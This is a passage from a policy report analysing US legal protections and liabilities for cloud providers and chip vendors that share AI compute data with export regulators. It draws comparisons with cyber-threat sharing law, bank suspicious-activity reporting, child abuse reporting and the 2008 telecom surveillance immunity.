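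The Chip Security Act would raise the same problem less often, because the location of a provider's own chips is usually not a customer record. The problem would arise if Commerce read "end user" to include the tenants who rent the chips. Congress could prevent this by stating that the reporting duty applies despite the Stored Communications Act.

Section 2703(e) gives immunity to companies that obey valid demands, but it names only providers of a "wire or electronic communication service". The next subsection, which requires companies to preserve evidence, also names remote computing services. A company that only rents out processing might therefore have to rely on the good-faith defence and prove that it acted in good faith.

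That preservation duty is useful in slow investigations. At the government's request, a provider must keep the relevant records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government asks again. The full 180 days would cover the whole 145-day run in the running example while BIS seeks a subpoena.

### Contracts with cloud providers and Nvidia

Cloud contracts protect customers' content more firmly than their usage records. In the standard agreement in force in 2025, AWS promised not to disclose a customer's content to any government except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. This promise did not cover account information, which AWS could release more freely under its privacy notice, for example to protect its own or others' security. Google Cloud similarly treated customers' stored data as confidential and covered most usage records in a privacy notice. Microsoft's 2025 data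 protection addendum, which covers Azure, gave broader protection because it also applied to personal data and other confidential customer information, and barred Microsoft from giving any of it to law enforcement unless the law required it.

A voluntary tip to BIS would break these promises wherever they apply, because nothing requires the provider to send it. Even where a privacy notice permits disclosure, the Stored Communications Act forbids it unless the notice amounts to the customer's consent. The largest AI customers also tend to negotiate their own contracts, which are likely to protect usage data more strictly.

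According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), all three companies offer confidential computing, and Microsoft and AWS let customers hold their own encryption keys. A provider that secretly built a way around these promised protections would face claims of deceiving its customers as well as breaching their contracts.

Nvidia's main legal risk comes from what it tells customers about monitoring. A customer who enrolled in Fleet Intelligence while it was optional could object if Nvidia then sent that customer's readings to BIS. Neocloud providers that enrol because of BIS audits would have weaker grounds to object. But their tenants may never have agreed to any monitoring or sharing, and the neoclouds may have promised them confidentiality.

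Standard cloud contracts limit damages, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. That limit is still high for a large AI customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 69 million chip-hours in the running example cost nearly $140 million.

A company that reports a crime to the authorities has one more defence, because US courts often refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would prevent such a report, especially if the report is no broader than it needs to be. This would help a vendor that reports smuggled chips, but it would do little for a provider that reports a lawful training run, however large.

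### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A model's weights and training code easily qualify. Usage totals might, because a rival could use them to estimate the size of the model a customer is training and when training might finish. A customer would find it harder to show that a chip's location has this kind of value. A company that discloses a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidence can be liable for the owner's losses, plus additional damages of up to twice that amount if it acted wilfully and maliciously. But if BIS keeps the information confidential, the customer may struggle to prove much loss.

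In 2016, Congress added an immunity for whistleblowers, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer at the chip vendor who privately told BIS about the diverted chips should qualify. The vendor itself might not, because "individual" usually means a human being. The Supreme Court read the word that way in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) when interpreting a different statute. The vendor could argue that it makes little sense to protect the engineer and punish the employer for the same disclosure, but a court might disagree.

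The immunity has other limits. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it would not cover a report saying only that a customer had passed 10²⁶ operations. It applies only to trade-secret claims, so the customer could still sue for breach of contract or under the Stored Communications Act. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have enough facts about why he did so.

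### State privacy and consumer law

State privacy laws add limited risk, because they protect people and the customer here is a company. California's main privacy law does cover the names and login details of the customer's staff who live in California, but it lets businesses cooperate with law enforcement about conduct they reasonably and in good faith believe may be illegal. Individuals can sue under it only over data breaches.

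Consumer-protection law is a more practical concern. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that breaks the promises in its privacy policy. They could easily bring a case against a provider that says it gives data to governments only when the law requires it and then volunteers a report.

### When the report is wrong

Suppose the customer's chips never left the approved country, but a rerouted network connection made them appear to have moved. The vendor tells BIS, the cloud provider finds out, and it cuts off the customer on day 100 of its training run. By then the customer has used 48 million chip-hours, which cost $96 million at the same assumed price.

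The customer's most direct claim is against the provider, for breach of the rental contract. Standard terms usually let a provider suspend an account that creates a security risk or could expose the provider to liability, so the dispute would be about whether the provider had sufficient grounds to suspend the account. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so if the provider lets the customer retrieve the latest copy after the suspension, the customer may lose days or weeks of work instead of the whole training run.

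The customer could sue the vendor for defamation or interference with its contract. It would have to prove that the vendor said something false, which is difficult if the vendor reported only the signal it received. Negligence claims are harder to bring, since many states don't allow them for purely financial losses.

States also protect people who report suspected crimes, to varying degrees. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), a bank wrongly suspected a customer of trying to cash a counterfeit cheque and called the police, who detained her. The California Supreme Court held that state law blocked nearly all her claims. California has since removed this protection for anyone who makes a false report knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Many other states already had a similar limit.

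A vendor that sent BIS every failed location check without investigating any would come closer to recklessness than one that first asked the customer for an explanation. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime. A claim under the federal Stored Communications Act does not depend on whether the report was accurate, and state protections for honest mistakes cannot defeat it.

The table shows how these claims apply to voluntary reports in the running example if the customer has not consented and there is no emergency.

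| Data | Stored Communications Act | Contract | Trade secrets | If the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing records: the foreign customer's name, payments and login addresses | Bars the cloud provider from telling BIS, which can use a subpoena | Depends on the provider; Microsoft's terms were the strictest | Weak claim | The provider may have named an innocent company |
| Usage totals: 69 million chip-hours and 40% utilisation | Bars the cloud provider from telling BIS; a subpoena may reveal the chip-hours, but utilisation needs a court order or warrant | Often less protected than contents, unless the customer negotiated more | Plausible claim | Low risk if the provider gives only measured figures; higher if it calls them a training run |
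| Chip location: the customer's own chips, responding from an unlicensed country | Probably does not cover the vendor, but its monitoring service is a grey area | Depends on what the vendor told the customer about monitoring | Weak claim; the vendor's engineer may have immunity | Low risk for a factual report of the signal; higher for an accusation of smuggling |
| Contents: the customer's model, code and training data | Bars the cloud provider from giving them to anyone | Clear breach | Strong claim | The customer's secrets are exposed even though it did nothing wrong |

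## How does the US cyber-threat sharing law protect companies, and would it cover compute data?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets companies share information about cyberattacks with the federal government and each other, and shields them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. Before it passed, the government often didn't know what attacks companies were seeing, partly because sharing that information carried legal risk. A regulator that wants compute data has much the same problem, so the Act is an obvious model for a safe harbour. If telemetry already counted as cyber-threat information, Congress might not even need a new law.

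### Permission to monitor and share

Under section 1503, a private company may monitor its own information systems "for cybersecurity purposes", including whatever its customers store or process on them. It may monitor another company's systems with that company's written consent. It may also share a "cyber threat indicator" with the federal government or other companies for a cybersecurity purpose.

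These permissions apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company can use them even when another law conflicts. A cloud provider can therefore give the government an indicator that contains customer records, even though the Stored Communications Act would normally bar it from disclosing them voluntarily. CISA 2015 also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises.

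The consent rule suits a service like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence fairly well. A neocloud can consent in writing to monitoring of its own machines, and section 1503 does not require separate consent from its tenants. But the monitoring must still have a cybersecurity purpose, so Nvidia could rely on the Act if it read a GPU's logs to find an intruder, but not if it read them to prepare for a BIS export audit.

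Sharing under the Act is voluntary, and the Act creates no liability for a company that declines. It gives federal agencies no power to demand indicators or to make a grant, contract or purchase conditional on receiving them. That list does not include export licences, but BIS would still need another legal basis to require indicators as a licence condition.

### The liability shield

Section 1505 bars any lawsuit against a private company for monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules, and requires courts to dismiss such a suit "promptly". Early dismissal can spare the company months of evidence-gathering, which it may have to go through before a court accepts an ordinary good-faith defence.

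To keep the liability shield, a company that shares indicators electronically with the federal government must also generally send them through a Department of Homeland Security system. Section 1504 makes this system, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated feed, the main route for protected electronic sharing. The department passes the indicators on to other agencies, including the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part. A company that emails BIS directly still has section 1503's permission to share an indicator, but it generally loses the liability shield.

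There are two exceptions. A company may discuss an indicator it has already shared, and a regulated company may contact its own federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat. A chip exporter could argue that BIS is its regulator, but that argument would help only if the message concerned a cybersecurity threat.

The Act has no general protection for companies that make honest mistakes. Suppose a cloud provider honestly but wrongly decides that a customer's usage totals are a cyber threat indicator and sends them to Homeland Security. On the most natural reading, the provider has not shared them "in accordance with" the Act, so the customer can sue. DHS and DOJ's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) is meant to help companies decide what to share, but a court could still disagree with their decision.

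The law also leaves unclear whether a customer could enforce a contract that forbids sharing. Section 1507 preserves contracts, terms of service and trade-secret rights, while section 1505 bars every "cause of action". If a provider promised never to give a customer's usage data to a government and then shared an indicator containing some of it, the provider would cite section 1505 in its defense. The customer would answer that Congress had no reason to preserve promises that nobody could enforce. A court might reconcile the two sections by refusing damages but letting the customer cancel the contract. A provider can avoid most of this dispute if the customer's original contract lets it share threat information.

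### Removing personal information

A company must remove personal information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat before it shares an indicator. It can review the indicator itself or use software configured to remove such information. The duty covers only information that the company "knows at the time of sharing" to be about a specific person, so a company that overlooks a name in a large log file has not necessarily broken the rule.

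If someone breaks into a customer's account, the provider can usually keep the intruder's login address in the report because it is directly related to the attack. It should remove the name of the customer's engineer who was logged in at the time. A corporate customer's name is not personal information, so the duty to remove personal information does not protect it. The provider would still have to show that the name was necessary to describe the threat.

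### Sharing between competitors

Rival companies may exchange indicators or help each other without violating antitrust law, as long as the information or help is meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. Section 1501 defines antitrust law to include the main federal statutes, the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws consistent with them.

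Section 1507 also provides that the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation or boycotts. Nor does it permit companies to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

Two cloud providers that spot the same intruder can therefore share information about how it got in, but they cannot use the Act to compare lists of who rents their chips, even to find a customer that has split a large training run between them. Asking about one named customer looks less like exchanging a customer list, but the exemption would still apply only if there were a cybersecurity threat. If the two providers agreed to stop serving a customer they both distrusted, the customer could call the agreement a boycott, so each should make that decision on its own.

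### What the government may do with an indicator

The Act exempts shared indicators from the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, and federal agencies cannot choose to release them under those laws. A company keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege when it shares an indicator, and it can designate the indicator as its proprietary information. It can also share an indicator with an agency that is deciding a case involving the company without breaking the usual rules on private contact with decision-makers.

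Section 1504 lets government agencies use indicators only for listed purposes. They may use them for cybersecurity, to identify a threat or its source, and to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They may also use them to protect children from serious threats, and to investigate or prosecute fraud, identity theft, hacking, espionage and trade-secret theft.

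Export-control enforcement is not on the list. BIS might argue that diverting chips to a weapons programme is a specific threat of serious harm, but an ordinary smuggling case would not qualify. For most of its work, BIS would need to get the same facts another way, such as by subpoena.

The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. The main exception lets indicators inform new cybersecurity regulations. The ban reassures a company that its report about a break-in won't become evidence in a regulator's case about its lawful business. But it would also stop a regulator from using compute data shared under the Act to oversee lawful training runs.

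Companies can still make disclosures that were already lawful, including reports of suspected crimes. If the Stored Communications Act does not cover the chip vendor, the vendor can tell BIS about the diverted chips, but CISA 2015 does not protect it from a lawsuit for doing so.

### Is compute data a cyber threat indicator?

The protections for shared data depend mainly on the definition of a cyber threat indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines it as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several listed items. These include probing a system for weaknesses, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, "malicious cyber command and control", and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. The list ends with a catch-all for "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat",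 which applies only if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

A "cybersecurity purpose" is "the purpose of protecting an information system", or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through a computer system that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to undermine the secrecy, accuracy, availability or general security of a system or its data. A computer or its data must therefore be in danger, so the risk that someone will use a computer to do harm doesn't qualify unless the harm reaches another computer.

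The limit on the catch-all is a serious obstacle for cloud providers because the Stored Communications Act is a law that prohibits disclosure. A provider could argue that section 1503 overrides that prohibition and that the catch-all therefore applies, but this argument is circular and would leave the limit with little effect. A provider is safer relying on one of the specific items.

The table shows how the definitions apply to four cases.

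| Case | Is the data an indicator? | What the company could share under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief mines cryptocurrency through a stolen cloud account | Yes | The thief's network addresses, how the thief got in, and the GPU activity that revealed the mining |
| A customer trains a model to carry out cyberattacks | Arguable during training; yes once the model attacks | The attack methods and targets; probably not usage totals alone |
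| A chip reaches a country for which nobody holds an export licence | No, unless someone defeated the chip's security | The tampering method, but probably not the chip's location |
| A customer carries out a lawful but very large training run | No | Nothing |

Suppose a small company normally rents eight GPUs, and a thief steals its password and rents 800 to mine cryptocurrency. The thief is using the provider's system without authorisation, and the law's definition of malicious command and control includes methods of unauthorised remote use. The provider can therefore report how the thief got in and what the attack looked like, including the sudden jump in utilisation if that is needed to identify the mining. It can also report the number of stolen chip-hours to describe the harm.

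Telemetry can therefore meet the definition of a cyber threat indicator as written. But the word "necessary" limits how much the provider can share. The victim's billing records from the previous year would probably add nothing to a description of the theft, so they fall outside the protection.

**The cyberattack model** is a harder case because the customer pays for its chips and has permission to use them. Training a model does not itself damage a computer, but it is an action on an information system, and the definition requires only that the action "may result" in an unauthorised effort against one. In 2015, the Senate rejected an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have required such an effort to be reasonably likely. A provider could cite that vote to support a broad reading.

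The customer would reply that, on this reading, almost any computer rental could count as a threat, since anyone might later use what they built to attack someone. Security firms also train models on attack techniques to find weaknesses before attackers do. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, and the customer might argue that these include writing and training a model.

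Even if training the model is a threat, the provider still has to show that its data describes something on the list. A record of 69 million chip-hours does not describe a method of attack, so the provider would need the catch-all, which is weakest for these customer records. The provider is in a much better position if it finds working attack code while lawfully monitoring its systems, or if the model starts probing other companies' networks. It can then share the methods and the targets, but the training run may already be over.

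When a chip is smuggled into an unapproved country, the exporter or buyer may have broken the law, but the chip still works as its new owner intends, and nobody has necessarily attacked a computer. The vendor's estimate of the chip's location helps enforce a trade restriction, which is a different purpose from protecting an information system.

The vendor has a better argument if someone tampered with the chip to hide its location. The Act defines a "security control" as a measure that protects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A location check alone probably doesn't meet that definition, but the chip's protection against unauthorised changes to its built-in software might. If the smuggler found a way around that protection, the vendor could share the method as an indicator. The vendor would have more trouble showing that the buyer's name or the chip's location was necessary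 to describe the weakness. Even if those details qualified, the Act limits how the government can use them, and BIS ordinarily could not use them to penalise the exporter.

A training run that reaches 10²⁶ operations does not threaten the security of any computer, though the finished model might be worrying for other reasons. The provider therefore can't rely on the Act to report the customer's name, usage totals or rental length. This is true even if the customer broke a promise in its rental contract to tell the provider about large training runs, because breaking that promise is not an attempt to compromise a system either.

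The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that Congress could widen its definitions. Adding the words "AI systems" would do little to extend the Act to compute data, because data-centre machines already count as information systems. To cover smuggled chips and lawful training runs, Congress would have to add purposes other than cybersecurity and let agencies use shared data for those purposes. That would be a large change to a law that won support partly because its purpose was narrow.

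The Congressional Research Service also raises the option of requiring some sharing, for example by cloud providers. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 already requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. Those duties concern attacks that have happened, so they don't cover a customer's training run either.

### Privacy objections and oversight

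Privacy was one of the main disputes in 2015. Senator Ron Wyden called the proposal "a surveillance bill by another name", and critics feared that companies would give the government personal information in bulk. They objected to the word "knows" in the duty to remove such information because it gave companies little reason to look closely. Senator Dean Heller's proposal to make companies remove anything they reasonably believed to be unrelated personal information failed by two votes. Critics also thought the permitted government uses went too far beyond cybersecurity.

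The Act requires the inspectors general of the main agencies to report on it every two years, including on any personal information that companies or agencies shared in violation of its rules. Their recent reviews have found no such sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2018 that the agencies had met the Act's privacy requirements.

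These findings count against the worst predictions, but they are weak evidence about compute data. Most of the indicators that the government's automated system distributes, such as malicious websites and the activities of known attackers, come from government agencies. An attack can often be described without naming anyone, but a report about a suspicious AI customer is useful to a regulator largely because it identifies the customer, so removing the identifying details would defeat its purpose.

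### Lapses and renewals

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025 (section 1510 of the U.S. Code, 2024). It lapsed during a government shutdown, and a funding law revived it about six weeks later, in November. It lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026. The annual spending law then extended it to 30 September, and a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

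As of 9 December 2026, the Act was due to expire again at midnight on Friday 11 December unless the House and Senate agreed on a stopgap spending bill that extended it. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a House bill to fund the government through 19 March included another extension. *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the House had passed its stopgap by 9 December, but the Senate had postponed a procedural vote on its own version.

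Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the most prominent opponent of a long renewal. He wants Congress to add free speech protections, including limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials as the law and runs the law's automated sharing system. Paul accuses the agency of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech. Supporters of a simple renewal answer that the Act concerns technical threats and gives the agency no power over speech.

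Paul's concerns about the Act predate that dispute. In 2015, he proposed denying the liability shield to companies that break their own privacy or user agreements, but the Senate voted it down. The proposal would have resolved the conflict between the shield and the contract clause in customers' favour. Lawmakers writing a safe harbour for compute data would face the same choice, because cloud providers have made many such promises to their customers.

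In November 2026, 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the law's protections (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). They asked for an extension through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Businesses argued that AI-enabled threats had made renewal urgent (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

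The Trump administration has also repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. The House's short extension suggests that the negotiators may not have put the ten-year version in the defence bill, though it could also be meant to keep the law in force until that bill is enacted. Paul will have less control over the outcome next year. Matishak reports that Democrats will take over the Senate and that Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee.

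When the Act lapses, companies keep its protection for anything they shared beforehand, but anything they share during the lapse is unprotected unless Congress makes the next renewal retroactive. During a lapse, the Stored Communications Act and antitrust law apply to new sharing, subject to their own exceptions. The September 2026 extension added only 72 days, about half as long as the 145-day training run in this report's example. A company would struggle to plan a long-term monitoring programme around protection that expires so often.

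There is little public evidence on whether the lapses reduced sharing. In an analysis updated in May 2026, after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service warns that companies "may be less willing" to share without the Act, but it does not report a measured drop. The short lapses would also be a poor test of the law's effect, because companies could expect Congress to renew it and had little reason to dismantle their sharing arrangements.

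The government's own figures are also hard to interpret. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped supplying them. The liability shield was in force throughout that period. Many companies may need legal protection before they will share, but it wasn't enough to sustain sharing through that system.

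## What do the protections for banks, online platforms and telephone companies show?

Congress has several times protected companies that give the government information about their customers. Banks must report suspicious transactions. They now file millions of reports a year, and courts have been interpreting their immunity since the 1990s. Online platforms must report child sexual abuse material. Telephone companies helped with secret surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2008 Congress passed a law to end the lawsuits that followed. The Defense Production Act protects any company that obeys an order issued under it.

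### Banks' suspicious-activity reports

Section 5318(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* lets the Treasury require financial institutions to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies can then use them.

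A bank that makes a report is not liable for it "to any person" under federal law, state law or a contract. The immunity also covers voluntary reports of possible violations. Congress added the words about contracts in 2001, whereas CISA 2015 leaves open whether its immunity covers contract claims. If a cloud provider had the same immunity as a bank, a customer could not sue it for breaking a promise of confidentiality by making a report.

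The immunity does not stop the government from suing or prosecuting the bank. The same immunity would protect a chip vendor from its customer's lawsuits, but BIS could still act against it. That would worry a vendor, because a report that its chips have reached an unlicensed country may also show that it failed to check the buyer properly.

### Does the bank have to act in good faith?

Federal appeals courts disagree about this. The leading case in customers' favor is the Eleventh Circuit's *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997). Patricia Lopez alleged that her bank twice gave federal agents details of wire transfers into her account based only on oral requests. The agents later got a warrant, and the bank surrendered her balance of about $271,000, of which the government eventually returned about $163,000. She sued under several laws, including the Stored Communications Act.

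The court held that a bank has immunity only if it suspects in good faith that someone may have broken the law or has legal authority for the disclosure, such as a statute or court order. An agent's spoken request provides neither, so the immunity covered only what the bank disclosed under the warrant.

The court decided a second case in the same opinion. BankAtlantic had told agents about unusual movements of money and then allegedly opened about 1,100 customers' records to them. The agents seized the accounts and later released 400 to 600 of them because they had no connection with money laundering. The court held that, on those facts, the bank needed a good-faith reason to link the disclosed accounts to the suspected activity. According to a later Eleventh Circuit opinion, BankAtlantic relied on grand jury subpoenas instead when the case came back. Under the same rule, a cloud provider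 could not hand over all its foreign customers' records just because one customer looked suspicious.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite view in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). According to Quimbee's *Lee v. Bankers Trust*, the bank asked Lee to resign, and he claimed that it had defamed him in a report to prosecutors. The bank would not say whether it had filed one. The court found that the statute gives unqualified immunity and does not mention good faith.

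In *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003), the First Circuit sided with *Lee*. Palmer Stoutt's bank reported him to the FBI after his $300,000 cheque bounced. The FBI arrested him and a grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges. He argued that the bank had known he was innocent. The court pointed out that Congress had removed a good-faith requirement from an earlier draft of the statute. It also reasoned that judges can rarely decide without a trial what a bank believed, so a good-faith test would expose even honest banks to long lawsuits. The court admitted that its reading would leave some victims of malicious reports with no civil claim, and called the balance of policy arguments "equivocal".

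The First Circuit's decision in *AER Advisors, Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019) shows how much such victims can lose. Two investors claimed that Fidelity had secretly lent out about 1.8 million of their shares, helped cause a jump in the price, and then reported them for manipulating it. Regulators investigated and took no action, but one investor and the pair's financial adviser each spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the investigations. The court held that Fidelity was immune even if it had filed the report to hide its own wrongdoing, which left only the government able to punish it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2020, according to Jones Day (2020), which represented Fidelity, so the disagreement between the circuits remains.

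The reading of the statute in *Lee* and *Stoutt* is probably the better one, but it isn't necessarily the better rule to copy, because Congress could choose any standard for a new law.

### Keeping the report secret

A bank may not tell the customer about a report, and doing so wilfully is a crime. The ban stops suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence. It also means a wrongly reported customer may never find out, and so never correct the mistake.

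Secrecy can also cause problems for the bank, which can't waive it. In *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002), decided by a federal court in Indiana, the bank complained that it could not claim immunity for a report without revealing whether it had filed one.

A cloud provider can often find the explanation for a suspicious workload by asking the customer. Regulators say that a bank may likewise discuss possible fraud with its customer as long as it doesn't reveal the suspicious activity report (SAR), according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. A cloud provider could follow the same rule and ask what a job is for, though a customer renting 20,000 chips might well guess the reason for the question.

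### Sharing between banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Each institution must first notify FinCEN that it intends to take part. It must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to file a report or close an account. An institution that follows these rules gets much the same protection from lawsuits as it gets for filing a report. According to the law firm Sidley, updated guidance confirms that the protection extends to suspected fraud and encourages banks to file joint reports.

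Cloud providers would want this power to catch a customer that splits a training run between them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, compare that tactic to "structuring", which means breaking up large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 level at which banks must report them. They propose that providers share information to detect split training runs. In the running example, two providers that each rent out 10,000 chips could discover that they have the same customer.

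However, Section 314(b) has no explicit antitrust exemption, and the commercial risk is greater for compute providers than for banks. A suspected money launderer is seldom a bank's most valuable customer, but a company that rents 10,000 chips may be one of its provider's largest, and a rival provider would be very interested in its usage.

Section 314(a) of the same law avoids that risk. FinCEN sends the names of suspects to thousands of institutions, which search their records and report any match to FinCEN alone. Competing cloud providers could answer such a request without learning anything about each other's customers, but the government can ask only about someone it already suspects.

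### Too many reports

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives FinCEN's figure for fiscal 2025 as 4.8 million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, which was still a record and 8% more than the year before.

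SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, argued in its 2018 brief supporting Fidelity in *AER Advisors v. Fidelity Brokerage Services* that any limit on immunity for reporting would expose firms to punishment by regulators if they don't report and lawsuits from customers if they do. Full immunity removes the risk of lawsuits but not the risk of punishment, so a bank in doubt will report.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when fines for missed reports are too high. Banks report transactions that they barely suspect, and the government can no longer tell which ones matter. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

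The same thing could happen with compute. In the earlier example, a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which should interest a regulator. If fear of a fine leads it to report anything slightly unusual, it might catch all 10 but also flag 10% of the other 990. It would then send 109 reports, and only 9% of them would be useful, compared with about a quarter at a 3% error rate.

Evidence on how useful the banks' reports are is mixed. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the banks that kept track said a median of 4% of their reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. That figure may be too low, because banks would like to file fewer reports and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators searched the banks' filings in 94% of their fiscal 2025 cases, but a search may find nothing,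 and those filings include routine reports of cash transactions.

Congress has since asked for better evidence. A 2021 law, included in the notes to the U.S. Code (2020), requires the Attorney General to report how much the data contributed to arrests, indictments and convictions. A compute-reporting law could require similar figures from the start.

Regulators are also trying to reduce the pressure on banks. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals under which regulators would focus mainly on "significant or systemic" failures in banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and less on isolated or technical ones. But some penalties are still needed. Egan and Heim write that banks largely ignored their original reporting duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

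### Platforms' reports of child sexual abuse

Section 2258A of Title 18 requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they have "actual knowledge" of it. The duty covers the same kinds of service as the Stored Communications Act, so it already applies to companies that rent AI chips to the public. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that forwards them to law enforcement. Since 2024, a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

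The statute does not require providers to monitor customers or search for the material, partly because a court might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent. A provider that does not search has little to report. In 2023, Facebook made nearly 18 million reports and Apple made 267. The two companies run different services, but Facebook also scans far more of what its users share.

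A similar rule for compute would let a provider avoid some knowledge but not all of it. The provider has to count chip-hours to bill customers, but it doesn't have to measure utilisation, and it might stop if knowing the figure created a duty to report.

Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from making these reports or preserving the evidence. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice or acts for a purpose unrelated to its reporting duties. It also loses protection if it acts recklessly, but only if it disregards a substantial risk of causing physical injury. If Congress copied that wording for compute data, an AI company that lost money because of a reckless report could almost never use the recklessness exception.

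Immunity for reporting a customer also does not settle whether the provider is liable for other actions it takes against that customer. In 2021, Google flagged a photograph that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler for a doctor, and closed his account, The New York Times reported the following year. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The reporting duty does not include closing accounts, so a provider normally relies on its terms of service to justify doing so. If a provider cuts off the AI customer on day 100, the suspension would do far more damage than the report, and the customer could still sue over the suspension.

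Volume is a problem in this system too. The national centre received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to work out which reports were urgent, in part because many platforms left out important details. A standard form with a few compulsory fields might help BIS more than additional reports would.

### Telephone companies and the 2008 immunity

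In December 2005, The New York Times revealed that President George W. Bush had authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without the usual court orders. Customers sued the telephone companies that had allegedly helped. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, they relied partly on Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in San Francisco that sent copies of internet traffic to a secret room.

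Federal law already protected a company if the Attorney General had certified in writing that no warrant was needed. But the government treated the existence of any such certificate as a state secret, so AT&T could not produce one in court. In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case against AT&T and held that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged mass surveillance was legal. With minimum damages of $1,000 per customer under the Stored Communications Act alone, AT&T potentially faced claims for billions of dollars.

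Congress responded in July 2008 with what is now 50 U.S.C. 1885a. A court must dismiss a lawsuit over help to an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of several conditions applies. One is that the company acted under a court order. Another covers counterterrorism surveillance between September 2001 and January 2007, and requires that the company had a written request stating that the President had authorised the activity and that officials had determined it was lawful. A third is that the company did not help at all. The Attorney General can keep secret which condition applies, so a dismissal doesn't reveal whether the company took part.

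The judge must accept the certificate if substantial evidence supports it, and may examine that evidence in private. The judge does not decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

Walker dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011. It rejected the customers' arguments that the law gave the Attorney General a power that belongs to Congress and took away their claims without due process. The court noted that they could still sue the government. But courts eventually dismissed the main lawsuit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, because the customers could not prove without secret evidence that the NSA had collected their data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

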